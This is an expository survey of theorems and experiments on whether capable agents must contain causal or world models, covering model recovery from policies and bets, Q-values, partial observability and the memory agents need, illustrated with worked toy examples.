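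Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, lists the assumptions of one version. In its example, an AI system controls a sprinkler and knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. The system receives a reward if the grass is wet and a penalty for using the sprinkler. The algorithm assumes that the observer already knows which variables the sprinkler directly affects and the probability of wet grass for each combination of sprinkler and rain. It only has to discover how the month affects the rain.

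This is a serious restriction if we want a world model in the usual sense, which describes what the agent's actions do. This version requires the observer to supply the action's immediate effects before recovering the rest of the network. It also requires an optimal agent. In a shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the extension to agents with some regret as work in progress.

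### Does somebody have to tell the agent what changed?

Richens and Everitt define an agent as a map from interventions to policies. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, another post from the fellowship, objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt's agent seems to have an extra sense organ outside the world that reports every intervention.

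Richens and Everitt reply that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder than coping with an announced one. An agent that does well without the announcement would do just as well if it received the announcement and ignored it. Such an agent satisfies the theorem's premise, so we can recover the causal network from its policy.

The reply is valid, but an agent with only its ordinary observations can't be exactly optimal under every change, for the same reason that no policy in the door game was best in both environments. The commuter can't even get close to optimal. Without an announcement, the lowest worst-case regret comes from driving with probability 0.4, which has a regret of 2.4 whether the road is certain to be jammed or certain to be clear. A commuter who always does this reveals nothing about the traffic.

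An agent that can watch the new environment for a while may be able to infer what changed. The planner in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) keeps a joint belief about the current state and the change. Yamin, Deka and colleagues ask what such an agent's memory must contain in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026). For a language model, however, announcing the change is natural, because somebody can describe the intervention in the prompt.

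### Is the causal model inside the agent?

Richens and Everitt say that the agent "must have learned" a causal model, by which they mean *informational equivalence*: anything one can compute from the causal network, one can also compute from the agent's complete policy. According to the summary post, "world model" is a misleading name for this. The theorem doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it decides, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that an agent consults a utility function.

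We can write an optimal program for the commuter that contains no causal network. Police and jam are yes-or-no variables, and there are four local interventions on each: leave it alone, reverse it, fix it at yes, or fix it at no. That makes sixteen combinations. For each one, the program stores how much better driving is than taking the train. If nobody interferes with the traffic itself, the four numbers are:

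| Intervention on the police | Advantage of driving |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Present exactly when they would have been absent | −1.8 |
| Always present | −3 |
| Never present | 3 |

Given a mixture, the program averages the stored numbers, weighted by the mixture's probabilities, and drives if the result is positive. This is optimal for the whole family. An observer can calculate from the −3 that police lead to a jam with probability 0.7, but the program never does this calculation and has no separate representation of police or jams.

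Now suppose the train becomes more comfortable and is worth 8 instead of 6. On an ordinary morning, driving is still worth 7.8, so the commuter should switch to the train. A program with the causal network and a separate list of payoffs can compute this once the list is updated, while the program with sixteen numbers keeps driving.

This matters for Richens and Everitt's suggestion that training across many environments could give an agent a causal model that it then uses for other tasks. Their converse result shows that the information is sufficient for other tasks, but not that the agent can use it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which adopts their definition of an agent, has to assume separately that agents make optimal use of their world models. Ruling out the program with sixteen numbers by its behaviour would require varying the goal too. *General agents contain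 world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can pursue many goals in one environment.

The summary post also points out that the recovered model depends on the observer's choice of variables. If one observer asked a person or a language model about sodium intake and blood pressure, and another asked the same agent about diet and life expectancy, they would recover different networks. The post therefore favors the term "implicit behavioral causal world model". Because the recovered network depends on the questions, it needn't match anything in the agent part by part, although a single internal model could still produce both sets of answers.

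If a system does well under enough interventions, a causal network could be recovered from it and be useful even if the system stores its knowledge in some quite different form. Richens and Everitt hope that people will be able to extract understandable causal models from systems that control things people don't yet understand, such as plasmas in fusion research.

Storing a list like the sixteen numbers becomes impractical in larger environments. With twenty yes-or-no variables, there are 4²⁰ combinations of local interventions, or about a trillion numbers to store. If each variable has at most three direct causes, a causal network needs at most 160 probabilities. A designer with limited memory would therefore have a good reason to use the network, but the theorem does not assume limited memory.

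## Achieving many goals and learning how the environment responds

The commuter's program of sixteen numbers could handle every change in the traffic, but not a change in what the commuter wanted. Richens and colleagues study the opposite case, where the environment stays the same and the agent has to pursue whatever goal it receives. They prove that if the agent does this well enough, for goals with enough steps, an observer can infer from its choices the probability that each action leads from any state to any other.

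### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, and they don't change over time. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal may require the agent to achieve several of these simple goals in order, as sub-goals, or to complete any one of several such sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

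The agent's policy is deterministic and chooses each action based on the history and the goal. It has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best policy completes a task 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must complete it at least 60% of the time.

This premise is about success in the real environment, so the probabilities recovered here are approximately the environment's own. Savage's axioms required only consistent preferences, so the probabilities in his theorem could be badly wrong about the world.

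### Reading a probability from bets

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.3, and the observer wants to find this number. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left first, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Turn right first, then push the closed door ten times and have it open more than k times.

After each push the robot has to get back to the closed door, but it can take as long as it likes. It can always get back eventually, so the return trips don't reduce its chance of success. The best chance for each alternative therefore depends only on the door:

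| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Right |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left |

An optimal robot turns right when k is below 3 and left when k is 3 or higher. The observer only needs to see the first move, because it commits the robot to one of the alternatives.

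Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts one half from the switch point and divides by the number of attempts, which gives (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25. Their proof of the general error bound omits the half, which gives 3/10 = 0.3. The difference is negligible with many attempts. With ten attempts, an optimal robot switches at 3 only if the probability is between about 0.259 and 0.355. That range excludes 0.25, so 0.3 is the better estimate.

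The robot can be far from optimal and still switch at the same point. Turning left at k = 2 would give it only 62% of the best possible chance, so it can't do that if δ is below 0.38. With δ = 0.5, it might switch at 2, 3 or 4.

In the causal theorem, the observer found the commuter's switch points by mixing interventions with known probabilities. Here the observer has no known probabilities to use, so the robot instead compares possible results of pushing the same door ten times, and those ten pushes provide the scale for measuring the transition probability. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole table of transition probabilities.

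### How accurate the estimate must be

If p is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

At the switch point k\*, the robot's choices imply that the probability of k\* or fewer openings is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and so is the probability of k\* or more. When δ = 0, both are at least one half, so k\* is the median. Chebyshev's inequality limits how likely a count is to be many standard deviations from its mean. With m attempts, k\* must therefore be within √(mp(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of the mean mp, and dividing by m gives the bound.

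For p = 0.3, δ = 0 and a goal of depth n = 10, the bound is 0.216. A goal of that depth has room for only four pushes, because each push uses two sub-goals, one for pushing the closed door and one for the result, and the opening turn uses another. Ten pushes need a depth of 21, for which the bound is 0.145. The bound is also quite loose, since the switch at 3 already gave the probability to within about 0.05.

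For any δ below 1, the bound approaches zero as the goals get deeper. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for the door, an optimal agent must handle goals of depth 4,201. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must do so for goals up to depth 42,001. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

The recovered model is weak on rare outcomes. With ten pushes, an optimal robot bets that any outcome with a probability below about 0.067 won't occur, so it doesn't have to know whether the door comes off its hinges once in twenty pushes or once in a million. Someone using the recovered model to check safety would probably care about these outcomes.

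### Immediate goals

Richens and colleagues' second theorem is about *myopic* agents, whose goals all concern the next state. Suppose the robot can push the door or kick it, and it pushes whenever the goal is an open door. The observer can infer that pushing is at least as likely to work as kicking, but can't narrow down either probability, because both actions might work 30% of the time, or always, or never. The general proof uses the same idea. Any choices an optimal myopic agent makes would also be optimal if all actions had the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects were.

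The myopic agent's policy still contains some information about the environment, because it shows which action is best for each outcome. Harwood and colleagues measured this kind of information when they counted n log₂ m bits for an optimal policy.

Both proofs depend on the agent having to compare an unknown probability with some scale. This doesn't require planning far ahead. The commuter made a single decision each morning and still revealed the probability of a jam, because the observer could compare it with known odds. Goals with many steps provide a scale in an environment that has no other.

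### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's premise for any δ below 1. The researchers instead measured how deep the goals could get before an agent's average regret exceeded 4%. The average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, which is also how the theorem's worst-case error depends on depth.

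| Training steps | Average error, goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 8,000 | 0.075 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For any fixed amount of training, asking about deeper goals soon stops reducing the error. More training does reduce it. Four times as many steps roughly halves the error at depth 600, as expected for agents built to estimate probabilities by counting. Each agent learned an explicit model of the environment from its training data and chose its actions by planning with that model. The extraction algorithm used only the actions, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from behaviour, even when the agent is unreliable, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

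### Randomising agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes the requirement that the agent never randomise. A robot that tosses a fair coin for its first move has at least half the best possible chance of winning every bet about the door, yet its behaviour reveals nothing about the door. The new theorem therefore requires δ to be below one half. Its error bound is also weaker. For the door with ten pushes and δ = 0, the bound is 0.32, compared with 0.145 for an agent that never randomises.

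The same paper extends the theorem to agents that can't fully observe the state, and the result holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Such an agent can move at random until it has pushed the closed door ten times, though it may never notice that it has achieved the goal. With no time limit, moving at random works as well as any other strategy, so the agent only has to make the right first move.

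The paper calls this counterintuitive and attributes it to the goals being defined by the true states, which the agent can't see. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent that always observed the same thing could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Adding a penalty for delay might also make the result false. The original theorem uses the same goals, so its proof doesn't test whether the agent can find its way around efficiently either.

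In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that the environment can return to its starting point, so an observer can repeatedly put the agent through similar histories. They recover a model that predicts observations but not hidden states. Nayebi also covers hidden states and randomising agents, and assumes only low average regret.

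### Fewer and simpler goals

Writing a bet about ten pushes as a formal goal requires listing all 1,024 possible sequences of the door opening or staying shut. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. The robot bets either on one or more openings in a row or on some number of failures in a row.

For example, suppose one push opens the door with probability 0.3. Three failures in a row then have probability 0.343, and four have probability 0.240. An optimal robot would therefore rather bet on three failures than on one opening, and rather bet on one opening than on four failures. These two choices show that the probability is between about 0.276 and 0.318, a narrower range than the bets about ten pushes gave. They need a depth of only 9. In general, the error now shrinks roughly as log n /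 n instead of 1/√n. Richens and colleagues had used bets on streaks in their experiment because those were easier to program.

The number of goals is still large because each transition needs its own. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) puts the number for the 2025 theorem at the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 21, that is 42,000 goals.

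Letcher and colleagues need far fewer because they look at the agent's value estimates as well as its choices. They study *model-free* agents, which learn how good each action is without learning transition probabilities. Such an agent usually computes each action's *Q-value*, an estimate of the total reward that will follow it, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose that for some goal an open door is worth 10 to the robot, a closed door is worth 4, and the Q-value of pushing is 5.8. Then 10p + 4(1 − p) = 5.8, so the probability p that pushing opens the door is 0.3. If pushing could have three results, the observer would also need the Q-values for a second goal.

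Letcher and colleagues prove that exact Q-values for one goal are almost always enough to determine the transition probabilities of a finite deterministic environment. If the environment is stochastic, Q-values for as many goals as there are states are almost always enough. With four or more states, some environments require more than one goal, because the Q-values for a single goal don't determine the probabilities even if the observer has them for every policy and discount rate.

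They also tested agents without an explicit model. In one experiment, an agent learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside this model came close to the best possible performance on goals that the original agent had never practised, such as reaching a certain joint velocity. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

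This is better evidence that a model can be recovered from an agent built without one than the 2025 experiment was. But the extraction works much better than the theory guarantees, since the theorem for this kind of environment and reward requires infinitely many goals. Some of the accuracy may come from the model the researchers fitted to the Q-values. In another test, one simulated car learned goals about its position and another learned goals about its velocity. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Perhaps both agents had learned the same slightly wrong physics, or the extraction had distorted both models in the same way.

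### Competence in some places only

The 2025 theorem assumes that the same maximum failure rate, δ, applies to every goal up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that choose each action deterministically from only the goal and the current state. It proves that if such an agent isn't exactly optimal, then for any δ below 1, its failure rate exceeds δ on some sufficiently deep goal.

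Small faults can add up. If an agent achieves 99% of the best possible chance of success on a task, and a goal requires it to do the task 69 times in a row, its overall chance is less than half of the best possible. So although the error bound approaches zero for any fixed δ, a real agent's δ will usually rise as the goals get deeper. Lu and colleagues' proof doesn't cover agents that also use their history, but memory alone probably wouldn't remove the problem.

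Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. Their bets compare exactly r occurrences with exactly r + 1. With ten pushes, an optimal robot prefers three openings to two, but also prefers three to four. This places the probability between 3/11 and 4/11, and their estimate is the midpoint, 0.318. For δ below one half and m attempts, they bound the error by

1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

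For the door with ten pushes and δ = 0, this is 0.045, less than a third of the earlier bound.

However, their algorithm needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to determine whether the agent's bets qualify for a certificate. It can therefore be used to check an agent against a known environment, but it isn't much use for learning about the environment from the agent.

They also show why an outside check is necessary. If an agent does badly on some set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy would do well on them. Suppose the robot wrongly treats the door as opening 60% of the time. It will switch at k = 6, and an observer who assumes it is competent will estimate 0.6. Richens and colleagues put this to use by assuming that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, rather than in the real environment. The same algorithm then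 recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, an agent carried out tasks in a maze with 625 states. When a key and a door were at transitions that the algorithm had certified, the agent consistently found the key and opened the door. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. The agent planned with an explicit but incomplete model, so the test shows that certification can find the accurate parts of a model already known to exist.

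### What "contain" means

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published the theorem in conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*, and the longer version is titled *General agents contain world models*. Richens, Abel and colleagues go further on the conference poster, with the slogans "Agents = World models" and "No model-free path to AGI".

Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They also make no claim about what the agent knows. Like the causal theorem, their result is about informational equivalence.

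One objection is that this is true almost by construction. Choosing between the bets amounts to judging whether one probability is above or below a series of values, so anything that always chooses correctly contains that probability. Yamin and colleagues point out that this theorem and the causal one both treat the agent as a map from a stated task or environment to a policy, and recover the model by varying the input. The extension to hidden states supports the objection, since it shows that for these goals the agent only has to work out which bet is more likely to succeed.

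We can write a program that fits this description. It stores a switching point for each transition (3 for the door) and a fixed route back to each state. It places every bet about ten attempts correctly but never predicts what will happen next or compares possible futures. Whether "3 out of 10" counts as a rough probability or as a rule about when to turn left depends on how the rest of the program uses it. This program would fail many other goals of the same depth, so it isn't a general agent in Richens and colleagues' sense. But their proof uses only the bets, so it doesn't distinguish this program from one that plans.

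The theorem is still informative despite the objection. For these goals, the robot has to commit itself with its first move, before it has ever pushed the door, so the information must already be in the policy. The goals are therefore an exception to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations because an agent can keep consulting the world itself. The theorem also implies that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model, because anyone who had the agent could compute the model from it. If nobody can learn how some part of the world works, nobody can train an agent that is sure to do well there on long tasks at the first attempt.

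The theorem doesn't establish that there is "no model-free path", because it leaves open how the agent acquires and stores information, and model-free training is one way of doing both. Letcher and colleagues used model-free training, and accurate models could be computed from their agents' Q-values. An engineer might still prefer an explicit model because it is easier to inspect and reuse, but that is a separate argument.

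It is also uncertain how much the result applies to agents with ordinary goals, rather than goals such as making a door open at most three times in ten. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also reveal the transition probabilities, and they suggest looking for simple ones that could be used in training. Letcher and colleagues got encouraging results with four ordinary goals, but they used Q-values, which provide more information than choices do.

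### New goals and new domains

Richens and colleagues argue that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to a changed environment (a new domain) than to pursue new goals in the same environment. Suppose the sticky door has a buzzer. On 30% of pushes the door opens and the buzzer sounds, and otherwise neither happens. The opening door might set off the buzzer, or the buzzer's circuit might release the latch.

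A robot with goals about the door and the buzzer doesn't need to know which explanation is true, because both give the same transition probabilities and so the same plans are best. As with the police and the jams, the direction of causation matters once somebody intervenes, so a robot that must cope with such changes has to know it. After an electrician disconnects the buzzer, a push still opens the door 30% of the time if the door was setting off the buzzer, but never if the buzzer's circuit was releasing the latch.

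The difference depends on what the robot itself can do. If it could disconnect the buzzer, the transition probabilities would include the effects of doing so, and the robot would have to know those effects to achieve its goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that transition probabilities carry some causal information, but leave open exactly how much causal information an agent with many goals must have.

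The comparison also assumes that both agents deal with the same variables. The causal theorem recovers only the variables that affect one particular payoff. A robot that only has to open the door, but must do so after any possible change to the wiring, can remain ignorant of everything else in the building. A robot that must achieve every goal in the building needs to know about the rest too, even if the wiring never changes.

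## What an agent must remember when it cannot see everything

The robot at the sticky door could always see its current state. Most agents see only part of their situation, so they may need to remember earlier observations to act well.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both biases are equally likely. An agent watches two tosses, hears a bell, and then has to bet on the next toss. The bell sounds the same whatever the tosses were, so the agent can bet well only if its internal state still depends on them.

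| Tosses seen | Coin favours heads | Next toss is heads | Next two are both heads | Next two are both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.605 | 0.075 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Two tails | 0.059 | 0.235 | 0.075 | 0.605 |

The second column gives the *belief state*, which is the probability distribution over the hidden states of the environment, given everything observed so far.

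### Belief states are sufficient

An agent that remembers only its belief state can still act optimally because, as *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) explains, two histories with the same belief give the same probabilities for everything that can happen later, whatever the agent does. An agent that saw heads then tails can therefore forget the order. It can also compute its next belief from its current belief, its action and the new observation, so it doesn't need to keep the history. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) traces this result to Åström in 1965.

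But an agent may be able to act optimally while remembering less. According to *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015), finding an optimal policy amounts to dividing the possible beliefs into regions, one for each best action. If the coin agent only bets on the next toss, it just needs to know which side is more likely. When it has seen one head and one tail, both bets are equally good, so one bit is enough, such as whether both tosses were tails. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1996) shows how to extract a controller with finitely many memory states from the solutions of some partially observed problems.

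Storing the current region isn't always enough, though, because the agent must keep any distinction that could affect a later decision. Suppose it will see more tosses before the bell. Two heads and four heads both favour a bet on heads, but if two tails follow, an agent that first saw two heads should think the coin equally likely to favour either side, while one that first saw four should still be 94% sure that it favours heads.

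### The smallest perfect predictor

Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001) leaves out actions and rewards and considers only prediction. A process produces an endless sequence of symbols. A predictor sorts the possible histories into states and bases its forecast on the state alone. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. (The word "causal" doesn't refer to interventions here.)

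Suppose a hidden fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and a lamp flashes red once for each heads and green twice for each tails. Once the flashes for a toss are complete, the next flash is equally likely to be red or green, but after the first green flash of a pair, the next is certain to be green. These two situations are the causal states, and a predictor can track them by remembering whether the number of green flashes since the last red one is odd or even. Remembering only the last ten flashes wouldn't always work, because all ten might be green, and the predictor then couldn't tell whether the number is odd or even.

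Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict as well as the complete history, and that any other states that predict equally well must subdivide the causal states, except for histories with probability zero. If a state mixed histories with different distributions over futures, its forecast would be an average of those distributions. As in Harwood's proof about regulators, mixing different distributions raises entropy, so the predictor would be more uncertain than necessary.

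To get a unique answer, they also require the predictor's state to have the lowest possible entropy, which measures how much the predictor remembers on average. Only the causal states meet this requirement, apart from relabelling. The lamp's two causal states have probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓, giving an entropy of 0.92 bits. A predictor that also remembered whether the last flash was red would have three equally likely states and an entropy of 1.58 bits, but would predict no better.

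As in Wentworth's theorem about limited memory, the predictor must distinguish histories with different futures to be accurate, and must merge histories with the same future to be minimal. Shalizi and Crutchfield require minimality because, following Occam's razor, they want the simplest description of a process.

The theorem also assumes that the process's statistics don't change over time, and that the predictor forecasts futures of every length as well as possible. A predictor that only had to forecast the next few symbols might need fewer states. To draw conclusions about agents that act, and that perform well but not perfectly, we need a way to derive predictions from their performance.

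### Turning predictions into bets

Nayebi makes this translation with two-way bets. A *test* is a sequence of actions and an event that may occur when the agent carries them out, such as "the next toss is heads". The agent bets for or against the event, then carries out the actions, and succeeds if it bet correctly. The probabilities of all the tests form the *predictive state*. The belief state is one way to store enough information to determine these probabilities.

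The events concern what the agent will observe, whereas those in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* concern hidden states. Observations may not be enough to tell different hidden mechanisms apart, so Nayebi aims for conclusions about predictions rather than mechanisms.

Let p be the probability of the event, m its distance from one half, and w the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. The better bet succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. The *normalised regret*, which is the share of the best possible chance of success that the agent gives up, is therefore

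δ = w · 2m / (½ + m) = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

After two heads, m is about 0.265 and the factor multiplying w is 0.692. If the agent's regret on this bet is 0.069, it must be betting on tails 10% of the time. If p is close to one half, the factor is close to zero, so we can infer almost nothing from low regret about how the agent bets.

Nayebi limits only the agent's average regret over some distribution of histories and tests, whereas Richens and colleagues assumed a limit on its failure rate for every goal. Suppose the average regret is 0.05, and half of all bets have an m of at least 0.25. The factor for those bets is at least ⅔, so the agent gets them wrong at most 15% of the time on average. Limiting only the average is a much more realistic assumption about a trained system, but it allows the agent to fail completely on bets that rarely come up.

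The distribution must also include enough bets the agent should clearly accept and enough it should clearly reject. Otherwise, an agent that always bets on the event could have low regret without remembering anything.

### Which histories can the agent merge?

Now suppose the agent's memory is the same after two heads as after two tails. It must then bet on heads with the same probability q in both cases. It makes the worse bet with probability 1 − q after two heads and q after two tails, which averages one half. Its average regret on the next toss is ½ × 0.692 = 0.346 whatever q is, so randomising doesn't help.

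Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this argument. If two histories end in the same observation but clearly call for opposite bets, an agent that merges them has an average regret of at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ) on those bets, where γ is the smallest m that counts as clear. To get a lower bound on its overall regret, we multiply this by how often such histories and bets come up. If the next-toss bet makes up a tenth of the tests, an agent that merges two heads with two tails has an average regret of at least 0.035 across all tests. An agent with an average regret of 0.02 therefore can't be merging them, but one at 0.05 might be.

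As with the rain tickets, the number of memory states the agent needs depends on the tests. Two are enough if it bets only on the next toss. If it also has to bet on whether the next two tosses are both heads, it should bet that they will be after seeing two heads, and that they won't be after seeing one of each. Merging those histories causes a loss of at least 0.173 on this bet. If we add a bet on two tails, the agent must also distinguish one of each from two tails, so it needs three memory states, one for each belief in the table. Nayebi accepts that a theorem of this kind can't show that an agent must keep distinctions that no task tests.

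Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, calculate how much an agent loses by having too little memory. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment with hidden states.) They look for a set of beliefs that each call for a different action, where any other action is worse by at least a fixed amount. The agent's loss depends on that amount, how often it has such beliefs, and how well its memory and current observation identify the right one.

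In their example, an object moves around a ring and the agent earns 1 at each step for naming the object's position. At each step the agent sees either the position or only how far the object has just moved. Suppose the ring has 16 positions, the agent sees the position at the first step and half the time after that, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. With perfect memory the agent can earn a discounted total of 10, and it can earn the same with 16 memory states. With eight memory states, the most it can earn is 7.75, because it can name the right position at most half the time when it sees only the movement.

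### Recovering the probabilities

An agent that always makes the better bet may reveal very little about the probabilities. In an example equivalent to one of Nayebi's, a machine draws a ball once, out of the agent's sight, then shows its colour at every later step. The ball is white with probability r, which is more than one half. The agent should bet on an event exactly when it would occur with a white ball. The best bets are therefore the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so no set of two-way bets can distinguish the two cases.

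To recover the probabilities, Nayebi uses known odds as a scale, as in the commuter example, and lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. Suppose the coin agent has seen two heads and chooses between betting on the next toss and lotteries that win with probability 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal agent prefers the toss to the first eight of these ten lotteries, so the estimate is 8/10, or 0.8, while the true probability is 0.765. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, an optimal agent's error is therefore at most 0.05, and an agent with an average regret of 0.01 has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.15.

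Nayebi also extends Richens and colleagues' recovery of transition probabilities to randomising agents with low average regret. For a fixed average regret, however, the error bound now levels off at about that regret as the goals get deeper, instead of approaching zero.

Even perfectly recovered transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a light comes on half the time, whichever of two buttons the agent presses. A hidden coin toss could decide either whether the light comes on or which button works, and the transition probabilities would be the same. But if the agent pressed the left button and the light came on, the right button would also have worked in the first case and not in the second.

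### Modules, emotions and convergence

Nayebi proves three further results about the internal organisation of agents, but each requires an extra assumption and is weaker than its name suggests.

*Informational modularity* requires the tests to fall into separate blocks, each making up a fixed share of the evaluation. As average regret approaches zero, the agent must then keep the distinctions that each block tests. Suppose it bets on a copper coin and a silver coin, and needs three memory states for each. It must distinguish nine combinations, but it could number them from 1 to 9 in any order and use a single table to choose its bets. It would then have the information for both coins, but no part of its program would deal with only one of them. So this isn't the theorem about distinct parts that Wentworth hoped for.

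The conclusion about emotion concerns *regimes*, which are hidden conditions that change what the agent should do. Nayebi assumes that whenever the best bets on a test are clearly opposite after two histories, the histories belong to different regimes. An agent with low regret must then track the regime in memory wherever the regime reverses the best bet. Nayebi compares such memory variables to emotions, which affect an animal's behaviour, attention and learning across many tasks. The comparison is about function, and Nayebi makes no claim about feelings.

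But the proof does not establish even the functional comparison. If we label two heads as one regime and two tails as another, a single bit that records which occurred satisfies the corollary. That bit affects one kind of bet, but not attention or learning. To show that an agent needs something more like fear or hunger, one would have to assume a family of tasks in which the same hidden condition matters almost everywhere, then show that one shared variable is better than many separate ones.

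*Representational convergence* means that two agents sort histories into the same memory states, though they may label the states differently. It requires both agents to have vanishing regret on the same tests, and every difference in their clear bets must show up as opposite clear bets on some test. Both memories must also be minimal, meaning they separate histories only when the clear bets differ. With all three bets in the coin example, two such agents would each have three memory states, and we could match one agent's states to the other's.

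Like Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem, the corollary depends largely on minimality. Without it, one agent could store the order of the tosses and another not, and both could bet perfectly, but the second agent's memory wouldn't determine the first's. The corollary also treats memory as a function of the whole history and doesn't address how the agent updates it. Two heads and four heads require the same clear bets on our three tests, so a minimal memory merges them. But an agent that merged them couldn't tell, after two more tails, whether it should still favour heads. An agent that keeps betting as new tosses arrive will therefore often need more than the minimal memory.

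Nayebi relates the corollary to the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the idea that different AI systems converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The corollary gives one possible reason for this convergence, but it allows any relabelling, so it doesn't predict that two networks will place the same things close together.

### When nobody announces the environment

The commuter in the causal theorem learned about every change from an announcement. Yamin and colleagues study agents that know their goal but must work out from experience which version of the environment, or *domain*, they are in.

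Suppose two domains require different actions at the same place for the same goal. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent does nearly as well in each domain as the best policy for that domain, it must hold some memory states at that place more often in one domain than in the other. For example, suppose the place is a fork that the agent always reaches, a wrong turn lowers its return by 0.5, and the agent falls short of the best policy by at most 0.05 in either domain. Ignoring discounting, it can take the wrong turn at most 10% of the time. Someone who could see only the agent's memory could therefore work out which way it would turn and name the domain correctly at least 90% of the time.

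This is a strong premise. An agent that reaches the fork without knowing its domain is in the same position as on the first morning of the door game.

Yamin and colleagues' own test environment, ForkWorld, has this problem. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In one domain the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. Nothing in the corridor reveals which domain the agent is in, so its memory can't differ between domains when it first reaches the fork, and therefore no agent in ForkWorld satisfies the theorem's premise. An agent can still take a step, see which way it moves, and turn back if necessary.

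The experiment still shows what trained agents remember after such a step. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the domain from each agent's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier did no better than chance for any of the four agents. The table gives its accuracy on later visits. The researchers also trained a small network to predict the agent's next position from its internal activity and action, and compared it with a baseline that always guesses the most common next position.

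| Agent | Reaches the goal | Classifier accuracy on later visits | Prediction error at the fork | Error when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Sees the last three observations and the actions between them | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |

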